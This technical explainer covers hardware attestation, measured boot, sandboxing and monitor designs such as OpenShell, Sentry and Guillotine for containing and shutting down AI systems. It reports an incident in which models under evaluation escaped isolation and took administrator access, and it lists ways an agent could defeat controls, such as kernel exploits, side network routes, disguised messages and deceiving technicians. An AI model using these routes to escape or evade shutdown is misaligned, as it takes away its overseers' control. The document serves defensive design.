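# Using hardware attestation to contain and shut down AI systems

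## What attestation adds to an AI shutdown

Hardware attestation lets a chip produce signed evidence of its identity, software and settings that others can check. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that a rented machine is genuine and runs the promised software. AI governance researchers have proposed also using it to help people shut down a large AI system when the system or its owner resists.

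Emergency shutdown is routine in other industries, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites refineries and chemical plants, where automatic safety systems halt a process under hazardous conditions. Those systems have to survive heat, corrosion and careless maintenance. Shutting down AI is harder because the safety system must also withstand a process that can write code, collect passwords and exploit security flaws.

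### Where a large AI system runs

A large AI system does most of its arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as graphics processors (GPUs). Each server also contains host processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, load the model and feed it data. A fast network connects the servers, and storage holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Control software, called orchestration, decides which job runs on which server and restarts jobs that crash. The chip maker NVIDIA also sells a processor called BlueField, which it says takes over networking, storage, security and orchestration so that the CPUs and GPUs are free for AI.

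The running example is a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, eight to a server. If one copy of a model fits on one server, the cluster can run 1,250 copies at once, and each can keep running without the others. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off switch. A shutdown that works on 99.9 per cent of the servers still leaves, on average, one or two of them running.

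An operator normally stops an AI system by entering a command in the control software, which sends it over the network to a helper program on each server. The helper tells the operating system to end the job, the accelerators go idle, and a confirmation is sent back. An intruder with enough access could alter any of this software. An altered helper could discard the command and send the confirmation anyway, or altered control software could restart the job a minute later on another server. In either case, the operator would see the jobs listed as stopped. Querying the servers about tampering does not help much, because the altered software would produce the answer.

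An incident in July 2026 made this a practical concern. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The AI agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Stop commands usually come from an administrator's account, so anyone with access to one may also be able to cancel them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the worry that agents that can escape their bounds might also be able to turn off a kill switch. The remedy is to put the stop mechanism where the system's agents cannot reach it, and to have a way of checking that nobody has altered it.

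### Evidence that altered software cannot forge

Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, illustrates the problem with self-reports by imagining that he asks a man named Phil to run a program in a protected environment. Phil says that he has done so. Bursell wanted assurance because he does not trust Phil, so Phil's word is worthless. Bursell, who heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, would get the assurance from the chip instead. He concedes that people can tamper with hardware too, but says that this is much harder than tampering with software.

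Attestation depends on a root of trust, a small hardware or firmware component that everyone has to assume works correctly because all later checks rely on it. The root of trust guards a private signing key. As the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains, the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key so outsiders can tell a genuine device from a counterfeit. Before a piece of code or configuration takes effect, the machine records a measurement of it. This measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated so that even a one-character change to the code gives a different result. Doing this stage by stage as a machine starts is called measured boot. The device signs the measurements and sends them to a verifier, a remote party or service that compares them with reference values, the measurements that approved components should produce.

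Suppose an intruder has altered the operating system on one of the 1,250 servers, and the server restarts. The altered system produces a different measurement, and it cannot sign a false one because it cannot access the signing key. It can send nothing or send invalid data, but neither will pass as evidence from an approved machine.

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" more loosely, for technical assurances about things such as a model's performance or fairness. Hardware attestation only identifies what a machine has loaded, and an approved model on approved software can still misbehave. The models in the July incident were the ones OpenAI had chosen to test, so measuring them would presumably have turned up nothing wrong. Attestation could, however, have supplied confidence in the machinery for stopping them.

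Many processors also provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it loaded. According to RAND, this protection holds even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. This makes a TEE an attractive place to run the code that decides whether an AI system may continue. However, the host still controls processor time and network access, so a compromised host that cannot read or change the protected code may still prevent it from running. A shutdown mechanism that relies on this code to send a stop signal can therefore fail.

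The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the ordinary stop command, it includes the control software, the network, and the helper program and operating system on all 1,250 servers. Attestation and TEEs reduce the number of components that must be trusted, but some remain. The Trusted Computing Group says that newer accelerators can exchange encrypted data directly with a protected virtual machine, so the host operating system no longer has to be trusted for traffic between the CPU and accelerator. It also warns that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces of a computation, remain a real risk, and that the software defending against them may have to be added back to the trusted computing base.

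These techniques come from trusted computing, a general effort to let one computer prove its condition to another. The standards body behind that effort is the Trusted Computing Group, whose specification for a security component called the Trusted Platform Module is now an international standard. Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020). They looked for ways to turn developers' promises into "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that outsiders can weigh against evidence, and listed remote attestation among the existing tools.

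The problem they identified was that TEEs (which they call secure enclaves) existed on general-purpose processors but not on the specialised accelerators that AI work was moving to. In one demonstration they cite, using a CPU enclave also slowed the training of a small image classifier from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes per pass through the data and lowered its final accuracy from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. They recommended that industry and academia develop hardware security features for accelerators, and singled out as especially promising a possible guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip. They were mainly concerned with theft and privacy, but the same guarantee would also matter for a shutdown, because a model that can run only on known chips can be found.

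Part of the request has since been met. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes the TEE in Nvidia's H100 accelerator as the most notable example. However, the paper found it unclear whether such environments could robustly attest to the identity of a specific chip, and most implementations at the time did not cover several accelerators in a cluster. This last limitation is serious for anything resembling the 10,000-accelerator example, where a large model may run across many chips.

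### A gate to act on the evidence

Attestation only produces evidence. A machine that fails the check keeps computing as before unless something else stops it. The Trusted Computing Group stresses that a verifier must have privileges to grant or withhold depending on the result, and that a verifier adds no security if it only records results in a log nobody reads.

A shutdown design therefore needs a gate, a mechanism that can withhold something the AI system needs to run. The gate could control the key that decrypts the model's weights, the network connection, credentials for other services, the supply of new work, the accelerator's permission to compute or, most crudely, electricity. OpenAI (2026) used a gate of broadly this kind after the July incident, when it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It could have done this without attestation.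 Attestation can add an automatic, hard-to-fake condition for opening the gate. The verifier checks a server's evidence, and only a server with the right measurements receives the key.

Once a server has decrypted the weights, it holds them in memory, so a gate that withholds the key has no effect until the server restarts. To halt a running system, the gate has to control something the system needs repeatedly, which is the reasoning behind approvals that expire unless somebody renews them.

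A cut cable or blocked packet leaves a system running if it blocks a stop command, but halts a system that needs renewed approval to keep operating. Engineers call the second design fail-closed, meaning that a fault or lost connection stops operation. This design also prevents a host from avoiding shutdown by starving the protected code in a TEE, provided that the host can't control the gate, because the gate treats a missing approval as a refusal.

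Fail-closed designs are expensive when they misfire. If the verifier checks each of the 1,250 servers every hour, it makes 30,000 decisions a day, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly reject three healthy servers daily. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the largest AI machines have almost no slack, so widespread failures can leave an entire computer idle. It also notes that a single bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. After a few days of such failures, an operator will be tempted to switch the gate off.

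A gate is also useless if the AI system can get what it needs elsewhere. Containment is meant to prevent this by limiting, from outside the system, which networks, files, credentials, devices and compute it can reach. Cutting off a server achieves little if the model has already copied its weights to a rented machine that no verifier checks. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

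### Who is stopping whom

How good a design has to be depends on who is resisting it. There are three cases to distinguish, because a mechanism that is adequate for one can be worthless in another.

When an operator shuts down its own misbehaving system, the people involved all want the shutdown to succeed. The operator owns the buildings, holds the keys and sets the verifier's policy. The system may have administrator rights on many servers, but it cannot physically open a chassis or rewire a board. The gate can sit in any equipment that the system's credentials do not reach, such as a separate security processor, a key server or a power controller. Speed is the harder requirement. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

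**An outside authority stopping an unwilling operator.** Governments have so far relied on the operator's cooperation. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not verify nationality at scale, so the result was a de facto global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order worked because Anthropic carried it out. Governments have poor options when a company is unwilling. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough, and cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026),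 would require certain entities to maintain a technical capability for shutdown, but an operator that holds this capability would still decide whether to use it.

Attestation looks more useful when the operator is unwilling, because it was designed for people who do not trust whoever runs the machine. But an unwilling operator has physical access, administers every server and may write the software being checked. A matching hash shows the authority only that the operator is running the software it declared, which is of little use unless someone independent has inspected that software. The Trusted Computing Group adds that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. Where they do, the company under suspicion may also vouch for the root of trust. With an unwilling operator, the verifier, the signing keys and the gate therefore all have to be outside the operator's control.

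Suppose that 50 of the 1,250 servers, containing 400 accelerators, are stolen or diverted to an unknown building abroad. The original operator can protect its model by withholding the key to the weights, but the chips will still run whatever their new owners load. Those owners supply the power and the network, have no reason to consult a verifier, and can spend months working on the hardware with laboratory tools. Any gate that still works must be inside the chip, such as a circuit that stops the chip from running without a valid licence.

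Reuel and colleagues list on-chip licence checks, and how to protect them against physical attack, among the open research questions. Packaging can be made to show signs of tampering, or to respond by erasing the chip's secrets or destroying the chip. It must also allow for the heavy cooling and fast connections that high-end accelerators need, and they found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

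## Restricting what the AI system can reach

Once chips are stolen, controls in the building they came from no longer work on them. While a system is still in that building, its operator decides what it can connect to, and those decisions determine how much a later shutdown has to achieve.

To contain a system, the operator lists every channel through which it could affect something else, closes all except the few the task needs, and puts the controls on hardware the system cannot write to. Someone must then test the controls by trying to get around them.

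Most systems that operators want to contain are agents. An agent is a program that sends a task to a model, carries out the action the model proposes, reports the result and repeats. The agent and the model often run on different machines, so cutting the link between them leaves the agent without further instructions.

### Listing the channels

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) calls any channel that carries a model's inputs or outputs a "port", and its design for isolating dangerous models depends on controlling every port. An agent on one server of the example cluster has at least seven ports.

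| Channel | What closing it prevents | What would defeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Copying weights or data out; attacking other machines | A second network card, or a permitted destination that forwards traffic |
| Files | Reading secrets; altering programs or security settings | A flaw in the operating system's kernel, or a shared folder missing from the list |
| Credentials | Acting as an administrator or customer | A real password left in a log, or a permitted one with too many rights |
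| Tools (services the agent can call) | Sending email, changing records, running code remotely | A tool with more powers than the operator realised |
| Devices | Using accelerators, drives or machinery directly | Hardware access that bypasses the checks |
| Other agents | Dividing up an attack; passing on secrets | Any place where one agent can write and another can read |
| Further compute | Starting copies elsewhere | A usable cloud account, or a person who agrees to plug in another machine |

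An agent can also combine channels. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, the agents in the July incident used software vulnerabilities and stolen credentials together to reach Hugging Face's production systems. Reviewing one channel at a time can miss such combinations, because a password in a readable file may give the agent access to a network route that its own settings forbid.

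### Refusing by default

A deny-by-default policy lists what the task needs and refuses everything else. The operator therefore doesn't have to think of every harmful action in advance, as they would when writing a list of forbidden actions. If the operator forgets something the task needs, the agent lacks that access, which is inconvenient but safe.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, works this way. It is one of two parts of the company's Open Agent Safety Platform. The other, Sentry, runs on separate hardware. OpenShell is still early in development, and NVIDIA numbers its current releases 0.1.

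NVIDIA's *Architecture* divides the work of restricting an agent among several components. The sandbox holds the agent and uses the Linux kernel to restrict which files it can open and which requests it can make to the operating system. The sandbox's only network connection is to a supervisor outside it. A gateway manages all the sandboxes and delivers policies and credentials to their supervisors. Inside the gateway, a policy prover checks proposed rule changes for risky new access, such as the use of a credential at a new destination, and holds back any change it flags until a human reviews it.

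When an agent tries to reach a website, the sandbox intercepts the request and identifies the program that made it. The supervisor checks the program and the destination against the policy and, if the request is allowed, opens the connection itself and relays the traffic. The agent holds placeholders instead of real passwords, and the supervisor substitutes the real password only in requests bound for an approved destination. A hijacked agent therefore can't copy the password to another machine, although it can still use it for anything the policy permits at that destination.

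The policy prover uses formal verification to check mathematically everything a policy would permit, instead of testing examples. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the prover can either prove that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or find a concrete action that exceeds it. This is a strong check on the policy, but it doesn't cover programming errors in the supervisor or a boundary that the operator drew too widely.

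OpenShell is stricter about where an agent can connect than about what it does once connected. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the default for each control, and several leave work for the operator:

- If a policy entry names a destination without setting request rules, the agent can send it any kind of web request.
- If the operator does set request rules, the default mode is "audit", which logs violations but forwards them anyway. An agent with supposedly read-only access to a database could delete a record, and the operator would get a log entry.
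- OpenShell will not start unless it can hide its own private files from the agent. By default, however, it will start without some of the operator's additional file restrictions if it cannot apply them, and raises a high-severity alert.
- On Kubernetes, a widely used orchestration program, a separate network plug-in has to enforce the outer network fence. With a plug-in that ignores the rules, the configuration lists a fence that does not exist.

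NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to learn what an agent normally does, then switching to enforcement. This is sensible for avoiding broken workflows, but anyone judging a shutdown design should check that the operator made the switch.

OpenShell also ties network permissions to particular programs. It records a hash of each authorised program when it first detects the program running, and refuses the program's network connections if the hash later changes. This detects a program replaced after the hash was recorded, but not one replaced earlier, because OpenShell would then record the altered program as genuine. Comparing the first hash with a reference value from a trusted source would also detect earlier replacements.

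Another optional setting limits the damage if an agent breaks out of its container (an isolated package of software that shares the host's kernel). The setting maps the container's administrator account to an unprivileged account on the host. It is off by default, and NVIDIA has not verified that it works with the component that gives containers access to GPUs, so the protection is least certain on the machines that run large models.

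OpenShell fails closed when its supervisor is unavailable. The agent cannot start until the supervisor has confirmed the boundary, and the sandbox freezes the agent if the supervisor disconnects. If the supervisor does not reconnect before a deadline, OpenShell ends the agent's process.

All of this works only if the agent can't compromise the supervisor, and how well the supervisor is protected depends on the installation. With Docker and Podman, two common container programs, the supervisor runs in its own container but normally shares a Linux kernel with the agent. An agent that exploited a flaw in that kernel could unfreeze itself, read the supervisor's credentials and open any connection that the machine can physically make. Running the agent in a virtual machine gives it a separate kernel, so it would also have to break out of the virtual machine. However, the supervisor is then an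 ordinary process on the host, and an agent that escaped could attack it.

### Guillotine's separate processors

Running the controls on a different processor avoids the problem of a shared kernel. *Guillotine*, which Mickens and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, is the most detailed published design of this kind. The paper reports no prototype or test, and the design would need new chips.

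A hypervisor is software that runs and supervises other software. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the software it supervises take turns on the same processor cores, and each can leave traces in a core's caches that the other may use to infer secrets. Guillotine has separate hypervisor cores and model cores. The hypervisor cores have their own memory, and the model cores have no wires to it. Private wires let a hypervisor core pause a model core, read and change its memory, step through its instructions one at a time, or cut its power.

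The model cores cannot operate a network card, a disk or even a GPU. To use one, a model core writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request, operates the device itself and puts the result back in the shared area. The hardware limits how often model cores can send these signals, so a model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with them.

This arrangement could be slow, because the accelerators in a large AI system do most of the computation and exchange data constantly. The Guillotine paper acknowledges that its design would make a model more expensive to run, but gives no measurements. A request to an accelerator also usually includes a program for it to run, and it is not obvious how a hypervisor core would quickly tell whether that program is harmless.

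The hypervisor can also lock the model cores' memory so that they cannot create new executable code, which is meant to keep a model from improving itself. But if the approved software included an interpreter, such as Python's, an agent could still write and run new scripts, because the interpreter reads them as data.

Before sending a model to a machine, an administrator's computer, called the control console, uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips running a valid Guillotine hypervisor. This applies the gate from the previous section to the model's weights. The Guillotine paper also calls for people to inspect the hardware regularly, both for tampering and for additions, in case a model persuades a technician to install something. An extra cable, for example, would not change the measurements of the approved software.

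If the hypervisor detects an internal fault, it reboots into offline isolation. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular heartbeat signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. Both rules are fail-closed, so a broken console would take every server attached to it offline, possibly all 1,250 in the example cluster.

Offline isolation is the fourth of six levels:

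1. Standard: the model can receive any input and send any output, subject to the checks on its ports.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them, as the console directs.
3. Severed: the hypervisor blocks every port but leaves the model cores powered, so that it can examine their memory or feed the model simulated inputs.
4. Offline: all cores lose power, including the hypervisor's, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. People can reconnect them later.
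5. Decapitation: the same as offline, except that the mechanism damages the cables, and people have to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the cores, the cables, the cooling and the rest of the infrastructure.

Severing is the best level for an investigation because it leaves the power on, and cutting the power would erase the machine's working memory. It requires a working hypervisor, but levels four to six use physical switches that do not depend on one. Decapitation and immolation do not affect copies of the model that have already left the building. Unlike offline isolation, though, they prevent a technician whom the model has deceived from quickly reconnecting the machine. Immolation would destroy the example cluster's 10,000 accelerators, so the operator would find even a very small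 chance of a false stop hard to accept.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Loosening isolation requires five votes, but tightening it requires only three. If a model won over four administrators, they could not release it, and the remaining three could still take it offline. But the published rule requires the same three votes for immolation, which destroys the data centre, as for probation, so three deceived administrators could destroy a healthy data centre. A real system would presumably need a higher threshold for irreversible levels.

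Guillotine also has a rule to stop models from cooperating with each other. Each hypervisor uses a certificate from a regulator to identify itself when it opens a network connection, and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors. Two models could still leave messages for each other on an ordinary website that both are allowed to use. Preventing this requires a short list of permitted destinations and a person or program to examine the traffic.

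Mickens and colleagues rely on a detector to recognise misbehaviour, but they treat it as a black box. They suggest using existing techniques, such as screening prompts and outputs or intervening in the model's internal calculations, and they include the detector in the trusted computing base. If it misses an attack, nothing triggers the hypervisor to pause anything.

### Sentry and the path to the model

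NVIDIA's Sentry, a commercial product, applies part of the same idea to existing types of hardware. It runs on BlueField-4, the current BlueField processor, which has its own cores and software and sits between a server and the network. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agents run on the company's Vera CPUs, and BlueField-4 is on the "node's only path to the model" (NVIDIA, 2026). The company describes Sentry as trustworthy even when the server's software is not.

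Sentry's proxy, DOCA Tower, intercepts traffic to and from the agent, decrypts it and compares each request with the operator's rules. DOCA Argus inspects the server's memory from outside for signs of an attack. Sentry combines the two, so a rule can depend on which software is making a request as well as where the request is going. According to a machine-written summary that NVIDIA published with its description of Sentry, rules can depend on container hashes, on whether a process is intact and on an approved list of software components. An operator could let a container use the model only while the container's hash matches that of the approved version, provided that something trustworthy recorded the hash.

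NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, which covers an earlier version, says that Argus's memory inspection extracts information only from kernel structures, the tables the operating system uses to keep track of things like running processes. This helps protect users' privacy, but it also means that Argus does not read an agent's plans from its memory. Running Argus on separate hardware protects Argus itself, but an intruder who controlled the kernel could still falsify some of the tables it reads, as malicious software has long done to hide itself.

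Sentry can also use specialised AI models to classify an agent's messages and detect when its behaviour drifts. These models can check traffic as it passes or examine a copy. If they examine a copy, the original message may arrive before Sentry raises an alarm. An agent might also disguise its messages, for example by encoding a password as innocent-looking text, which decrypting the connection would not reveal.

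NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") and Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* repeat the claim and attribute it to NVIDIA, but neither reports an independent measurement. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that few details are available about what the claim means. Digital Trends reports that NVIDIA also said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but mentions no re-run of the incident to support this.

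NVIDIA says that its BlueField-4 security software can enforce policies on up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) of traffic per second. At that rate, one gigabyte could get through in ten milliseconds. If the millisecond figure is right, a block would come soon enough to stop someone from copying most of a large model's weights, but not a password, which would fit into the first packet. The delay before the violation is detected is probably more important, and the figure does not include it. Hardwareluxx points out that Sentry's reliability depends on how operators configure its rules and on whether the monitoring recognises bad behaviour at all. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that the platform also does not make a model honest or prevent it from making mistakes.

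### Is it really the only path?

When the agent and the model run on different machines, and BlueField-4 carries all the traffic between them, blocking that traffic prevents the agent from getting its next instructions from the model. This is a good place to restrict the agent because it needs the model continually. The block fails if the agent can get answers by another route.

The simplest alternative is to run the model on the agent's own machine. NVIDIA's *What is the best sandbox for running GPU-accelerated LLM agents* (2026) promotes an OpenShell setting that lets a sandbox use a GPU, including to run a model. NVIDIA also offers NemoClaw, a package that combines OpenShell with openly available models and can run on personal computers. In these set-ups, the agent's messages to its model don't have to cross a network, so a network processor cannot block them. A BlueField-4 in the machine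 can still prevent the agent from reaching anything outside, but the agent can keep planning and working on whatever files it has. Stopping it then requires control of the GPU, the CPU or the power supply.

A capable agent that lost its approved model might also turn to a different one. It could run a smaller model on the CPU, or call a model through an outside service that the policy permits. "The model" in NVIDIA's phrase should therefore mean any model the agent could use, and the operator has to write the policy to cover all of them.

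A second network route is harder to spot. According to WWT, a technology integrator, a compute tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which runs inference and training, contains two Vera CPUs, four GPUs, one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 network cards. If software on the tray can send data through one of the ConnectX cards, the data bypasses the BlueField proxy. WWT says that Argus can still report metadata about traffic on InfiniBand, a fast type of network for linking servers, by analysing the host's kernel memory. This metadata may reveal a connection, but blocking it might require rules in the network switches.

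Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes Sentry's position on the path as a feature of one particular NVIDIA design. NVIDIA's claim could be correct for a server that has only a CPU and a BlueField-4, but it does not automatically apply to a tray with five network devices or to a building that is wired differently. Many servers also have a management controller with its own network port, through which administrators can restart the machine remotely.

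An operator can test whether BlueField-4 controls all of a server's connections. A tester takes full administrator rights on the server, tells BlueField-4 to block everything, and then tries to reach the model and the internet through every interface. A colleague watches the network switches, since the server's own reports are not reliable. The tester should also try to change BlueField-4's settings from the server, because the AI system could reach a separate processor that accepts commands from the host. Any change to the cabling, firmware or network settings is a reason to repeat the test.

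Cutting off an agent's access to its model may not stop a script the agent has already started, such as one that deletes files or attacks a neighbouring server, because the script can run without the model. Help Net Security writes that Sentry can quarantine an agent and stop it. Operators should ask exactly which processes Sentry stops, and test it with a script that keeps running after the agent loses access to its model. Guillotine's hypervisor cores could directly pause the processor running the script.

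### One supplier on both sides

NVIDIA makes the Vera CPUs that run the agents, the Rubin GPUs that run the models, the BlueField-4 processors that monitor them, and the software on top. Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA therefore supplies both the monitored system and its monitor. Separating the processors should help against an agent that has taken over its server, but it does not help much against a fault that affects the monitor and the monitored system at once.

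A library that both the server and its watchdog use could contain a mistake that affects both. An intruder who got into NVIDIA's firmware-signing systems might be able to issue approved but malicious updates for both. Engineers who wrongly assumed that a connection was harmless when they designed the server could make the same assumption when they designed the watchdog. Attestation would not rule out these faults, because NVIDIA would be vouching for both products. The company also has a commercial reason to play down weaknesses in either one.

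There are arguments for using a single supplier. Its engineers know both products in detail, and an outside company might struggle to build a monitor that reads another firm's hardware from below the operating system. OpenShell's code is open to inspection and can run on other makers' processors. Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers for now, according to HotHardware, which also notes that AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta are missing from the list of more than 100 partners. A buyer who wants the same functions from an independent supplier may have to build some of them.

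Guillotine's separate cores do not avoid the problem, because the same manufacturer might well make both kinds. Mickens and colleagues instead want laws to specify how hypervisors like Guillotine must work, regulators to query running machines for attestation evidence, and inspectors to visit the data centres and check the enclosures and kill switches in person.

A cheaper precaution is to add a second, cruder control from a different manufacturer. A network switch can disconnect a server's ports, and a power controller can turn the server off, without relying on NVIDIA's software. Neither can replace Sentry in daily use, because they cannot distinguish forbidden requests from permitted ones. They give the operator another way to cut off a server if BlueField-4 fails, as long as their administrator passwords are not stored anywhere the agents can read.

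## Measuring boot and configuration state

The controls described so far work only while each server runs the right software with the right settings. If someone switched OpenShell back to audit mode on one server, the server would keep running its model as usual, and an intruder could falsify its status page to hide the change. Measured boot lets the verifier detect such changes if the measurements cover the settings as well as the code.

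### One server starting up

Consider one of the 1,250 servers in the example cluster. Its main circuit board has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a separate chip, which holds a signing key and a set of numbered registers for measurements. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) prescribes what the firmware must put in registers 0 to 7. The document is written for PCs, but servers with the same type of firmware generally follow it too. A start-up would go like this:

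1. The processor comes out of reset and runs its first code, which only the manufacturer can change. This code hashes the main firmware and records the result in register 0.
2. The main firmware records its own settings in register 1, code from plug-in cards in register 2, and those cards' settings in register 3.
3. The firmware measures the boot loader into register 4 and the boot loader's settings into register 5, then hands over control.
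4. The boot loader measures the operating system's kernel and the options it will pass to the kernel.
5. The kernel measures the hypervisor and starts it. (In some systems, the two are a single program.)
6. A small launch program measures the containment policy, then applies it.
7. The launch program measures the model-serving software and the code that checks approvals, then starts them.

Each boot stage measures the next by recording its hash before giving it control. Altered firmware could record false hashes for everything that loads after it, but it can't remove its own hash, which was recorded before it ran. No earlier stage measures the first code to run, so that code has to be part of the root of trust.

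The kernel's options need to be measured as well as the kernel. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which describes a tested server with AMD processors, includes an option that turns on the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. Someone could remove that option without changing the kernel file. *Other Trusted Boot chains*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, says that the widely used boot loader GRUB records the kernel's command line and every command it executes in register 8, so the removal would show up there.

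The Trusted Computing Group leaves registers 8 to 15 to whoever supplies the operating system. Its specification covers the first three steps in detail, but not the containment policy or the approval-checking code, which are specific to a shutdown. The designer has to write the launch program for those, although Linux has tools that help. IMA can hash a file before the kernel opens it, and dm-verity checks each disk block against stored hashes as the system reads it.

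The specification also requires firmware that fails to measure an essential component to put an error value in registers 0 to 7, so those registers will not match any approved machine. A manufacturer may let the owner turn measurement off, but the firmware must then disable the TPM. The verifier would receive no evidence, which a fail-closed design treats as a refusal.

### Why secure boot is needed too

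Secure boot checks a signature at each stage and stops if the signature is missing or invalid, while measured boot records a hash of each stage and continues. Dave, Banerjee and Patel (2021) observed in *CARE* that most earlier systems did one or the other and very few did both. A shutdown design needs both because each catches attacks that the other misses.

Suppose an intruder installs an old version of the hypervisor with a known security flaw. If the supplier's signature on it is still valid, secure boot lets it run. Measured boot reveals the old version because its hash is not among the verifier's current reference values. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the firmware in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. Secure boot can show that the firmware is authentic, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA still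 approves of it.

If the intruder installs unsigned firmware instead, measured boot will record it and then let it run. The verifier would not release the key to the model's weights, but the firmware would still control the server and could attack neighbouring servers. Secure boot stops unsigned firmware before it runs, even when the server cannot contact the verifier.

Secure boot also tends not to check configuration. A containment policy is usually a text file, and someone can weaken it without changing any signed program. It would be sensible for the launch program to require a signature on the policy, but an older, looser policy might also have a valid signature. The verifier needs the policy's hash to know which version is in force.

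TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* lists register 7 as recording the secure boot policy and the authority that verified the software. A verifier can use this register to detect whether someone has turned off secure boot or added their own signing key.

A corrupted file can cause a false stop by preventing a server from starting. CARE, which Dave and colleagues designed for small embedded devices, replaces damaged code with a good copy from protected memory. Their prototype restored a damaged block of roughly one kilobyte in about a third of a millisecond, and the checks lengthened start-up by 8 per cent. The test program was only 5.6 kilobytes, so the results are a weak guide to server performance, but a server would also benefit from a protected spare copy of its firmware.

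### The extend rule

A TPM has only a few registers and a start-up produces many measurements, so several measurements have to share a register. Software can't write a value of its choice into registers 0 to 15. It can only extend them, and the TPM then calculates:

new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement since the last reset and on their order.

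Suppose the launch program uses a register that starts at r₀, all zeros. The program first measures the containment policy, giving m(P), and then the model-serving software, giving m(S). An intruder changes one line of the policy so that an agent previously limited to the model server can reach any address. The altered policy has the measurement m(P′). The table compares the approved start-up with one that loads the altered policy and one that loads both approved items in the wrong order.

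| Start-up | After the first item | Final register |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | A₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m(P)) | A₂ = H(A₁ ‖ m(S)) |
| One policy line changed | B₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m(P′)) | B₂ = H(B₁ ‖ m(S)) |
| Serving software loaded first | C₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m(S)) | C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ m(P)) |

A₂, B₂ and C₂ all differ. In the second start-up, the serving software is approved, but the changed policy has already altered the register, so the final value still differs. The third start-up would be dangerous even though both items are genuine, because the model would run briefly with no policy in force.

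To disguise the changed policy, the intruder would need a measurement x for which H(B₁ ‖ x) equals A₂. No one knows a practical way to find such an x for a modern hash function, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with a 256-bit hash.

An easier attack would be to reset the TPM and feed it the approved measurements while the altered system kept running. To prevent this, the Trusted Computing Group requires the TPM and the host processor to reset together. A person with tools and access to the circuit board might still be able to reset the TPM alone, so this requirement protects better against an AI system than against an unwilling operator.

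Firmware must leave serial numbers and clock readings out of the settings it measures, so that identical servers can produce identical values and one set of reference values can cover much of the cluster. But the values also depend on the order of measurement, so harmless changes can alter them. If a technician moves a card to a different slot during a repair, the firmware may measure the cards' code in a different order. This would change the final value of register 2 and could cause a healthy server to fail its check.

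### Event logs and quotes

From a mismatched register, the verifier can determine that something changed, but not what. The server therefore also keeps an event log, which lists each measurement, the register it went into, and a description of what was measured. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes how the server sends the log and the registers to the verifier, which compares them with a manifest of reference values.

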